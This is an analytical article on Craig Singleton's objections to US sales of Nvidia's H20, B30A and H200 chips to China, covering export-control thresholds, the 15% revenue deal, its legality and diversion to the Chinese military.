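# Craig Singleton on Nvidia's chip sales to China, from the H20 to Blackwell

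## Craig Singleton and the H20 chip, to July 2025

Craig Singleton is a former US diplomat who directs the China Program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington policy institute that works on national security. According to biographies from FDD and the 21st Century China Center, Singleton spent more than a decade in government security posts, mostly working on East Asia, and has been a lecturer on Chinese grand strategy at Stanford University. Since February 2025 Singleton has also been a senior adviser at Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy that helps companies manage political risk.

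Singleton opposes selling advanced Nvidia chips to China, arguing that compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, is a strategic asset that should not be traded like an ordinary commercial good. On an April 2026 briefing call, which FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026) summarises, Singleton said Congress should not expect export controls to be perfect and should instead ask whether they cause "strategic friction" for China and give the United States more time.

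Singleton was drawn into a dispute over one product, the H20 chip. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, built the H20 for Chinese customers and kept its performance just below the limits that the US government set in October 2023. The Trump administration halted sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume.

### What the controls are for, and how they measure a chip

US export law covers goods that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential of any other country", a phrase that Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) quoted to the Commerce Secretary. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, applied that principle to AI chips and cut China off from Nvidia's A100 and H100. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser at the time,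 later gave the reasoning in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025): the most capable AI systems will bring military and intelligence advantages that the United States should never surrender to a strategic competitor. The controls apply to all of China, not only its army, because Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" moves commercial technology into military use, so a sale to a civilian buyer gives little assurance that the military won't get the chips.

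Nvidia responded with the H800, a slightly modified H100, and sold it in China for nearly seven months in 2023. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. In October 2023 BIS closed the gap that had allowed these sales with a new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which rewrote 3A090, the category of controlled chips. The law firm Kelley Drye wrote in *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* (2023) that the revised controls were aimed at high-end chips critical for military use.

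The rule relies on two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Multiplying by bit length puts fast low-precision arithmetic and slower high-precision arithmetic on one scale. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, and it catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. Export Compliance Daily set out the thresholds, which work as four separate tests:

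| Category | TPP | Performance density | H20, at TPP 2,368 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any | Not covered |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Depends on density |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Not covered, by a margin of 32 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Depends on density |

The H20 can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 296 × 8 = 2,368, which is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. Its 16-bit speed is 148 trillion operations per second, and 148 × 16 gives the same result.

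The H20's TPP of 2,368 is under 2,400 but well over 1,600, so the chip escapes control only if its performance density is also below 3.2. Its silicon must therefore measure more than 740 square millimetres (2,368 ÷ 3.2). The narrow margin on TPP matters because at 2,400 the density limit drops to 1.6, and a chip would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon to stay outside the rule. The H20 evidently passed. *The H20 Problem* (April 2025), by Tao Burga, Arushi Gupta and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, places it outside 3A090, in categories with much looser conditions, and Nvidia sold about a million H20s in China.

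Fortune's *Nvidia manages sales beat despite China restrictions hanging over AI chip giant* (2025) says Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US restrictions, while critics say Nvidia intended the same design to work around them.

### Why a slow chip can be good at inference

TPP and performance density both measure arithmetic, which suits training, where a chip performs enormous numbers of calculations on large batches of data. Inference, which means running a trained AI model to produce answers, often depends more on memory. A language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again. Each fetch involves fairly little arithmetic, so the processor often sits idle waiting for data, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor, then limits the speed. With more memory capacity,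 fewer chips can hold a large model, and each can serve more users at once.

Nvidia reduced the H20's computing power but left it with a lot of fast memory. IFP said the H20 is about 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference, but acknowledged that the H100 is much better for initial training. The 20% estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which published it on 9 November 2023, within a month of the new rule. It is better read as a rough indication, since it may not hold for every model and workload.

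There is less doubt about how the H20 compared with Chinese chips. IFP estimated that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, had about 60% of the H100's inference performance, and that Huawei had parts for only about a million of them. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, said in The Decoder's *Former officials say Nvidia's H20 chip will aid China's military AI* that the H20 had more memory bandwidth than any Chinese chip then available. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), made the same point about its high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor.

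When BIS first wrote the controls, developers used inference mostly to serve customers after a model was built. By 2025 they also used it to build models. They had models generate synthetic training data and learn tasks by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 gave better answers when they used more compute on each question. So a rule that limited only training speed did not cover a growing part of what it was meant to restrict. BIS controlled high-bandwidth memory sold separately, but a Chinese company could still buy the same memory attached to an H20. IFP proposed either controlling chips packaged with restricted memory or adding memory bandwidth to the rule's measures.

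### April 2025: the licence requirement

In early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion of H20s. At roughly $12,000 each, that is about 1.3 million chips, more than China's existing stock.

IFP argued that these orders were probably already illegal. A separate US rule bars the export of such chips for use in a Chinese "supercomputer", defined as a system that reaches 200 petaflops (200 thousand trillion operations per second) at 32-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet. By IFP's count, about 2,700 H20s reach that speed, and they would fit in about 15,000 cubic feet. To stay legal, the buyers would have had to split their chips among nearly 500 clusters, whereas companies normally build clusters as large as possible. IFP's count uses the chip's speed in TF32, a reduced-precision format. At the chip's slower speed for full 32-bit arithmetic, the threshold is about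 4,500 chips, and the buyers would still have needed nearly 300 clusters. IFP had no direct evidence of an illegal cluster, but its inference from the size of the orders is reasonable.

For a few days it looked as if the sales would go ahead. On 9 April NPR reported that the administration had dropped its plan for new curbs after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. Huang had paid $1 million for his seat, according to the NPR account cited in *Trump caving on Nvidia H20 export curbs may disrupt his bigger trade war* (Belanger, 2025). On the same day the government told Nvidia that it would need an export licence, a case-by-case permission from the Commerce Department, to ship the H20 to China. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

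According to Nvidia's securities filing (2025), the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which chips exchange data) or a combination of the two. The government had therefore started to restrict bandwidth, which TPP leaves out. Its stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. IFP made the same argument, but it published its paper on 15 April, six days after the government had notified Nvidia, so the paper cannot have prompted the decision.

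Investors treated the licence requirement as a ban, though formally it was not one, and Nvidia's shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading, as Fortune (2025) reported. AMD, whose MI308 chip came under the same restriction, fell 7.6%. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments that it could no longer use. It took a charge of $4.5 billion, according to its quarterly results (Nvidia, 2025), which also show $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the same quarter, before the requirement took effect. The company expected to lose a further $8 billion of H20 revenue in the next quarter.

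### July 2025: the reversal

Huang criticised the restriction publicly but avoided criticising Trump. "The president has a plan," he told analysts in May, adding, "I trust him" (CRN, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Decries US Export Curbs*). In July he told CNN that Americans need not worry about the Chinese military using Nvidia's chips, because Beijing knows that Washington could cut off the supply at any time. Thorbecke (2025), in *Huang Is Right About the Real China AI Race*, called this optimistic. Huang's assurance also fits poorly with the procurement record that Singleton's colleagues Jack Burnham and Miles Kershner described that month in FDD's *Reversing Previous Restrictions, Washington Allows NVIDIA To Sell Advanced Chips to China* (2025). They wrote that Chinese military units had bought Nvidia chips instead of domestic ones because the latter performed worse.

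Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later, Nvidia announced that it would resume applying for H20 licences, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. The licence requirement stayed in place, but Nvidia wrote in a blog post quoted by S&P Global (2025) that the government had "assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted".

Officials gave several reasons for resuming H20 sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the resumption as part of an agreement reached in trade talks with Beijing, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked it to a deal on rare-earth magnets, The Hill reported in *Democrats blast Lutnick for reversal on China, semiconductors*. China dominates production of these magnets, which American weapons makers need. A month earlier, Bessent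 had ruled out a "quid pro quo" of AI chips for rare earths, Reuters reported in *China Curbs on Rare Earths for US Weapons Weaken Trump's Tariff Hand*.

Lutnick also played down the H20, calling it Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, as Szkutak (2025) reported in *20 national security experts urge Trump administration to restrict Nvidia H20 sales*. That may be a fair ranking for training, but it is a poor guide to inference. On 30 July, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, argued instead that refusing to sell would speed up China's own chip development, as Pan (2025) reported in *White House Adviser Defends Nvidia Chip Sales to China Amid Bipartisan Skepticism*. His argument is close to Nvidia's own case for keeping its share of the Chinese market. It fits poorly with the talk of a trade concession, because both can be right only if Beijing bargained for something that would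 hold back its own chip industry.

### The letter of 28 July

Within days of the reversal, Burnham and Kershner called it a mistake in an FDD brief that Singleton did not write. They argued that it would help China's AI developers in the short term while Chinese chipmakers caught up. They also wrongly described the H100 as once export-compliant.

Singleton was one of 20 people who signed a letter to Lutnick dated 28 July, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2025). The others included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral also at FDD. The letter is Singleton's only known statement on the H20 between April and July 2025. It shows which arguments Singleton was willing to endorse, but because so many people signed it, it is poor evidence of how Singleton would have put them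 or which mattered most. Singleton's own extended argument came in a podcast interview in August.

The signatories called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities" because, they said, it outperforms the H100 at inference. Their source was the IFP paper, which Fist, who also signed the letter, co-wrote. The letter therefore adds the signatories' support to the SemiAnalysis estimate, but not a second measurement.

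They also argued that selling chips to China leaves fewer for Americans. The H20 uses many of the same components and packaging lines as Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, which was reportedly sold out until late 2025. The argument is good for new production but weaker for the H20s that Nvidia had already made and written off in April, since blocking their sale would not have freed the factory time used to make them.

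The signatories wrote that they "fully expect" the People's Liberation Army to use the H20, and the models it supports, in autonomous weapons, surveillance and battlefield decision-making. They cited a US official's statement that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, which is evidence about one developer's conduct. The claim about the H20 was a forecast, although Beijing's stated policy and the army's past purchases make it plausible.

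They also warned, in an objection that would have applied to almost any chip, that reversing a security restriction during trade talks would confuse allies and encourage Beijing to ask for more. Any of the 24 other countries under the same licence requirement might do likewise, they added. House Democrats had written to Lutnick the day before with a similar objection to using export controls as a bargaining chip. Neither letter changed the policy, and in August the administration made the licences conditional on receiving 15% of the revenue.

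## The August 2025 revenue-sharing deal and Singleton's objections

Under the deal, Nvidia would pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD would pay the same share on the MI308, its AI chip for Chinese customers. Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported these terms on 10 August in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*. Trump confirmed them the next day, according to Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). By then the Commerce Department had begun issuing H20 licences, as Freifeld reported in *US to take cut of Nvidia, AMD chip sales to China*.

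### What the government wrote down, and what the companies paid

The government did not publish a rule requiring the payment. In an August filing quoted in Capital Brief's *Nvidia beats earnings, launches US$60b buyback but shares fall*, Nvidia wrote that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15%. *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025) reported Nvidia's warning that any request for the money could lead to litigation and help competitors that had no such arrangement. AMD used almost the same words in its report for the quarter ending March 2026, when there was still no regulation.

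The sales were small. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, gives about $60 million of H20 revenue under the August licences, or about 5,000 chips at roughly $12,000 each. AMD earned about $390 million from MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025. A 15% share of those sums comes to $9 million from Nvidia and $58.5 million from AMD. HotHardware's *NVIDIA, AMD To Pay 15% Of Chinese H20 And MI308 AI Chip* had estimated that Nvidia alone would owe $3.45 billion if it sold 1.5 million H20s.

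There is no public evidence that either company paid anything. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December 2025 that the company was ready to pay if it shipped chips to China, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax* (2025). AMD started shipping later that month, but its report the following spring still described a request for the money as a possibility.

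### The podcast of 20 August

Singleton discussed the deal in a friendly interview on the podcast NatSec Matters, *The New Frontiers of the US-China Tech Competition* (2025), which was rerun on 31 December as *The Race to Control Global Tech*. The host, Michael Allen, works at Beacon Global Strategies, the consultancy behind the podcast, and mostly agreed with him. Chips took up roughly the first third of the 40-minute conversation, which also covered polysilicon, laser sensors and display screens, so Singleton made most of these objections in a sentence or two each.

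Singleton called the deal a "profit-sharing agreement", but it shares revenue. A share of revenue is due even on a sale that makes no profit, and it is larger than the same percentage of profit. At Nvidia's overall gross margin of 71%, 15% of revenue is about 21% of gross profit. The error does not affect Singleton's objections.

### A price on export licences

Singleton said the deal "monetizes risk". In Singleton's view, it turned export controls into a toll and signalled to Beijing and the chip industry that "at the right price, advanced U.S. compute can flow to China". An official reviewing a licence application should ask whether the sale would endanger national security, but once the government takes a share of the revenue, every refusal also costs it money. Singleton also said the deal blurred a bright line and weakened deterrence.

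The administration had promised the licences in July, weeks before anyone reported a fee, which counts against the idea that money bought them. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, is quoted in Gordon (2025), *U.S.-China chip war*, describing the 15% fee as an add-on to the trade truce. The line was also less clear than Singleton suggested, since Nvidia had sold the H20 legally until April.

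In *Trump's Political Tax on Nvidia Chips to China*, the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, made a version of the objection that holds even if the fee did not cause the decision. It accepted that there could be good reasons to allow H20 sales, but argued that by taking a cut, the administration implied either that it had overstated the danger or that it was willing to ignore it. Either way, Congress would have less reason to believe the next national security warning.

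Singleton's worry about precedent has held up better. Gordon reported that, within days, Treasury Secretary Bessent called the deal a "beta test" and asked "why not expand it?" The administration later imposed a 25% charge on sales of the stronger H200.

### Whether the deal was legal

Singleton said that "we haven't seen an actual legal determination" that the deal was legal, but he did not call it illegal. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) identifies two possible legal obstacles. The Constitution (Article I, Section 9, Clause 5) forbids the federal government from taxing exports, and 50 U.S.C. 4815(c) forbids BIS from collecting fees for considering or issuing export licences.

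Together, the constitutional ban and the statute make the charge hard to defend. The ban does not cover user fees, which pay for a government service, but a user fee must bear some relation to the cost or use of that service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo, which is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses a harbour. A charge of 15% of revenue has the same problem. If the government could show that it was a genuine fee for processing licences, the statute would seem to prohibit it.

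Nvidia and AMD needed the government's permission to make the sales, so it would be hard to accept a government argument that they had volunteered to pay and that there was therefore neither a tax nor a fee. Congress could change the statute to let BIS charge for licences, as the Congressional Research Service noted, but an ordinary law cannot override the Constitution.

So Singleton's objection was sound, and if anything cautious. No court has settled the question, partly because the companies best placed to sue wanted the licences. When the government licensed AMD's MI325, a more powerful chip, in February 2026, it avoided a direct charge on the export by using a 25% import tariff instead. The tariff applies when the chips enter the United States for inspection on their way to China.

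### The H20 against Huawei's Ascend

Administration officials defended the sales by calling the H20 "heavily deprecated", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US-Nvidia Chip Revenue-Sharing Deal Is 'as Clear as Mud,' Former Official Says*. Singleton replied that America's fourth-best chip is still China's best option. He said the H20 "leapfrogs anything that China can build on its own", though he acknowledged that China might have chips that Americans had not heard of.

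The closest Chinese rival in 2025 was Huawei's Ascend 910C. Its speed and memory figures below are estimates that SemiAnalysis published in April 2025.

| | Nvidia H20 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | about 780 trillion |
| Memory capacity | 96 gigabytes | 128 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 terabytes per second | 3.2 terabytes per second |
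| Volume | 1.3 million ordered in early 2025 | at most 200,000 in 2025, counting all advanced Huawei chips |

Singleton was wrong about processing power. The Ascend does about five times as much arithmetic per second as the H20 and holds more data in memory. But the H20 has 25% more memory bandwidth, which matters most for inference. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* estimates that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference and that the Ascend reaches 60% of the H100's performance. These estimates imply a larger gap, with the H20 about twice as fast as the Ascend, though this figure is rough because it combines two separate estimates.

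This may explain why Gordon wrote on 14 August that Ascend chips "compare favorably" with those Nvidia sold in China, and two weeks later that the H20 was still ahead of what Chinese companies could produce. Which chip is better depends on the task and on Nvidia's software, which Chinese developers already knew.

Singleton's case is much stronger on volume. In a letter of 18 July, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), cited an estimate by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. If all of them were Ascend 910Cs, the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had ordered would together provide about 23% more arithmetic capacity than Huawei's chips and eight times as much memory bandwidth. Kessler's estimate may be too low. He was defending the controls to Congress when he gave it, and the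 Institute for Progress thought Huawei had parts for about a million Ascends. A million Ascends would provide far more arithmetic capacity than the H20s, but less memory bandwidth.

Moolenaar also said officials were wrong to judge the H20 by how it ranked against other American chips. The controls are meant to limit what China's military can do with AI, so he argued that officials should consider how much a sale adds to what China already has. That depends on which chips Chinese buyers can get at home in large numbers.

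This seems right to me as a test, but it has a consequence that Singleton did not discuss.

As Chinese chips improve, the United States can sell better ones without adding much to China's capability. Moolenaar accepted this and proposed a floating limit, set slightly above the best chips China can make.

### Nvidia chips in the Chinese military

Singleton said there was "plenty of evidence" that "these chips" had ended up in China's military and in supply chains linked to its intelligence services. He gave no examples, and it is unclear whether "these chips" meant the H20 or Nvidia's chips in general.

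There is good evidence that the Chinese military has obtained Nvidia chips in general. In January 2024, Reuters reviewed Chinese tender documents and found that military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought small numbers of Nvidia chips that the United States had banned. Singleton's FDD colleagues Burnham and Kershner also relied on procurement records in July 2025. That December, after the podcast, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed to new evidence that the Chinese military was acquiring and using American chips (*China wants an AI-powered military built with Nvidia chips*, 2025).

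However, procurement records don't prove that the chips arrived or show what the buyer did with them. A tender shows only what a buyer wanted, and a contract award shows only who agreed to supply it. The purchases that Reuters found involved far too few chips to train a leading AI model. Those chips were also already banned, so the purchases are evidence of smuggling or resale as much as of what happens when Washington permits a sale.

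Small purchases can still matter for inference. DeepSeek's R1 model has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. A single server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model. A military unit could run a capable model on its own premises with those eight chips, and a licensing officer could not expect to notice eight missing from a shipment of thousands.

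Wang expected private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent to buy the vast majority of the H20s. That is a fair reply to Singleton's endorsement of a comparison by Matt Pottinger and Liza Tobin, who likened selling these chips to China to selling nuclear missiles to the Soviet Union. Nuclear missiles have no civilian use, whereas most H20s would have gone to companies running chatbots and other commercial services. The military risk is real, but Singleton's evidence supports a claim of some diversion to military use, not a claim that this would be the chips' main use.

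### The message to allies

Singleton also said the deal would confuse America's partners, because Washington tells them "not to sell into China's compute stack" and then appears to approve its own companies' sales. Singleton expected allies to hedge in response.

The H20 reversal, which the administration announced in July 2025, was inconsistent with its AI Action Plan from the same month. The plan called for pressing allies to align with US controls and not to fill the gaps those controls leave, according to David Feith, a former Trump administration official.

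In December 2024, for example, BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China and, according to the Congressional Research Service, applied the restrictions to South Korean producers. One of them, SK Hynix, supplies Nvidia. A Korean company therefore needs American permission to sell a Chinese customer the kind of memory that comes inside a licensed H20.

Singleton's complaint about fairness is a good one, because the Dutch and Japanese companies that lose sales can reasonably ask why Nvidia should not lose them too. In the administration's defence, Washington mainly asks Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking machines, and a country can withhold those while selling finished chips without contradicting itself. Selling the chips may even reduce China's incentive to build its own. Singleton's prediction about hedging is weaker, because Singleton did not name an ally that had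 loosened its controls in response.

### What Washington got in return

Singleton's last objection was that the United States was giving up leverage "in exchange for seemingly nothing", although earlier in the same interview he had described what it was getting in return. China produces about 90% of the world's rare earths, and when it restricted exports, American carmakers warned the White House that they might have to stop their assembly lines. Singleton said the White House had needed a face-saving way out, and that by August Beijing was approving magnet exports for many, but not all, American companies.

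"Seemingly nothing" is therefore an exaggeration if it refers to the trade truce as a whole. The American Action Forum thought access to rare earths might justify some added risk from H20 sales. It is unclear how much of that access China granted in return for the H20. The clearest exchange was over chip-design software. BIS lifted its licence requirement on that software in July after China agreed to resume licensing magnets, according to the Congressional Research Service. Lutnick also tied the H20 to the magnets, but Bessent had ruled out such a trade in June.

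Singleton had a better argument about how long each side's concession would last. Beijing was granting magnet licences for six months at a time, and Singleton said it could cut off supplies "in a matter of weeks or days". Washington could also stop issuing chip licences, as it had shown in April, but Chinese companies would keep the chips they had already bought and could use them for years. In *China Won't Get Addicted to America's Chips*, a letter to the *Wall Street Journal* that September, Singleton (2025) agreed with two other critics that sales would turn "scarcity into stockpiles". Stockpiling was realistic because antitrust terms that Beijing set in 2020 require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors.

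Chinese companies bought very few H20s. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the chip, and in August officials urged companies to avoid it. In his letter, Singleton presented this as proof that Beijing was committed to self-reliance. It also weakens the complaint about lost leverage, because a chip that Beijing discouraged its own companies from buying was probably not worth much in a trade negotiation. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Beijing might instead be using its security complaints to press for access to more advanced chips. If so, the H20 had become a starting point for bargaining. Trump had already said he might let Nvidia sell China a weaker version of Blackwell.

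## Scaled-down Blackwell chips, the H200 and the market-share argument, August 2025 to October 2026

On 11 August 2025, Trump confirmed the 15% deal on the H20 and ruled out selling China the full version of Blackwell, which he said no other country would have for five years. But he said he might agree to a Blackwell that was "somewhat enhanced — in a negative way", with 30% to 50% taken off, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025).

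Nvidia already had a candidate in the B30A, a Blackwell chip for Chinese customers. Fortune (2025) reported later that month that the chip would run at about half the speed of the B300, Nvidia's main Blackwell chip. The White House blocked the B30A before Nvidia could sell it, so its specifications and price come from press reports.

### Why halving a chip does little

A B300 contains two processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The B30A would have had one die and four stacks, and so half the processing power and memory bandwidth. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, but more and faster memory. The table uses IFP's performance estimates and 2025 prices.

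| Chip | TPP | Multiple of the H20 | Price | TPP per $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 2,368 | 1 | $10,000 to $13,000 | 180 to 240 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 6.7 | $40,000 to $55,000 | 290 to 400 |
| B30A | about 30,000 | 12.7 | about $22,500 | about 1,330 |
| B300 | about 60,000 | 25 | about $53,000 | about 1,130 |

The B30A's TPP is nearly 19 times the 1,600 threshold for very dense chips and about six times the 4,800 threshold for any chip. Its reported memory bandwidth, 4.0 terabytes per second, is no higher than the H20's. The B30A would therefore have helped more with training, which needs the processing power that Nvidia had cut from the H20, than with inference.

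Developers train large models on clusters of thousands of chips, so they care more about the cost of the whole cluster than the speed of each chip. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the IFP paper, argued in *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead* that China could buy twice as many B30As and get the same result.

Buying two chips instead of one does add some costs. IFP assumed that a server with eight B30As would cost 55% as much as one with eight B300s, so two of them would cost 1.1 times as much. The cluster would need twice the networking equipment, because it would have twice as many chips to connect, but only about 0.8 times the energy. IFP weighted these figures by each item's share of the cost of a typical B300 cluster, which is 71% for servers, 19% for networking and 10% for energy:

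0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24

A Chinese company would therefore pay about 24% more than an American one for the same performance (IFP's summary rounds this to 20%). The energy figure is the least certain, since IFP took it from H20 and H200 servers, but it has little effect on the total. If two B30A servers used as much power as one B300 server, the Chinese company would pay 26% more. IFP thought Chinese state subsidies could easily cover the extra cost.

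A cap on the number of chips would restrict China much more than a cap on the speed of each one. IFP estimated that if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, American companies would obtain 31 times as much new compute as Chinese ones. Its summary uses that figure, but its estimate of about 12 times, with smuggling at the 2024 rate, is a fairer starting point. Selling the B30A would reduce the American advantage to 4 times if China bought 26% of Nvidia's planned output, and to 2.4 times if it bought 45%. Both estimates assume that Nvidia could make more chips to meet the extra demand. China would obtain more compute than the United States, 1.1 times as much, only in an extreme case where it supplied 45% of the whole US industry's AI chip revenue.

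Singleton is not known to have commented during this period on the B30A or on Trump's idea of a weakened Blackwell. In August, he objected to the H20 partly because he thought it was better than anything China could make. It is fairly safe to infer that this objection would apply with more force to a chip with over 12 times the H20's processing performance.

### From the B30A to the H200

Trump said in late October that he might raise Blackwell with President Xi Jinping, but after they met he told reporters that they had discussed chips but not Blackwell, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025). Days later he was firmer on *60 Minutes*, saying of the most advanced chips that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States", as quoted in Foundation for American Innovation's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing* (2025).

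That wording left some room for a chip with half the performance. The White House ruled that out by telling federal agencies not to license the B30A, according to *US reportedly blocks NVIDIA B30A AI chip sales to China* (Kamel, 2025), which cites Reuters and The Information. Nvidia had already sent samples of the chip to several Chinese customers.

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. The government would collect its share as an import tariff, according to the Deutsche Welle report *Trump says US will export Nvidia H200 chips to China* (Kapoor, 2025). The permission did not extend to Blackwell or its successor, Rubin.

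Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the discussions, who said the administration reasoned that Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. The comparison is weak because Huawei's CloudMatrix system can compete with a much smaller Nvidia server only by linking 384 Ascend chips, and a customer can link Nvidia servers too. IFP had made this point in October, and argued that it was more useful to compare performance per dollar and how many chips each company can make.

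The H200 was a smaller concession on price than the B30A would have been. Nearly four H200s are needed to match the processing power of one B300, and they would cost at least $150,000 at IFP's 2025 prices, against $53,000 for the B300. The price of an H200 may have fallen since. But the H200 was a big step up from the H20, and its TPP is more than three times the limit that BIS set for any chip in 2023. Alex Stapp of IFP called the decision a "massive own goal".

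In comments Deutsche Welle published on 9 December, Singleton said Chinese companies wanted H200s but the Chinese state was "driven by paranoia and pride": paranoia about backdoors and dependence on American chips, and pride in its own. He added that even with Washington's approval, "Beijing still has to let them in". He did not say there whether Trump should have approved the sale, but he had opposed selling the much weaker H20, so he almost certainly opposed selling the H200 too.

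### What Chinese companies ordered and what they received

Singleton's caution about Beijing proved right for about seven months. On 13 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to review H200 export applications case by case, under a rule described in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Among other conditions, the Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the product, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

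Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about two million H200s by then. China blocked the chips at customs that month, and two weeks later conditionally cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 between them, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. Beijing also told technology companies to pause their orders while the State Council, China's cabinet, pursued a review to reduce dependence on US chips.

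On 24 February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In May, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but still none shipped, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. Commerce Secretary Lutnick blamed the Chinese government, which he said wanted companies to keep investing in domestic chips. Singleton had said much the same in December.

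Beijing relented in July. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, cited analysts who thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent later received about 10,000 each.

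*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That is about 2% of Nvidia's reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. If the chips were all H200s, Nvidia sold roughly 44,000 to 60,000 of them at IFP's 2025 prices, or more if it charged less.

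Washington had approved far more than that. Records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 list licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the licences date from December 2025 to May 2026. Tencent and its subsidiaries had approval for 150,000 chips, twice the reported limit of 75,000 H200s per customer. Either several Tencent companies held separate approvals or the total includes AMD chips. If the companies held separate approvals, the limit was looser than it looked and did less to stop buyers from making up for slower chips with more of them.

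### The case for keeping Nvidia in China

Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and by October he put it at zero. On this view, the controls were handing Huawei a market that Huang expected to be worth $50 billion by 2026, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*.

Part of the market-share argument is that when Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei if they can, and Huawei can spend the revenue on designing a better chip.

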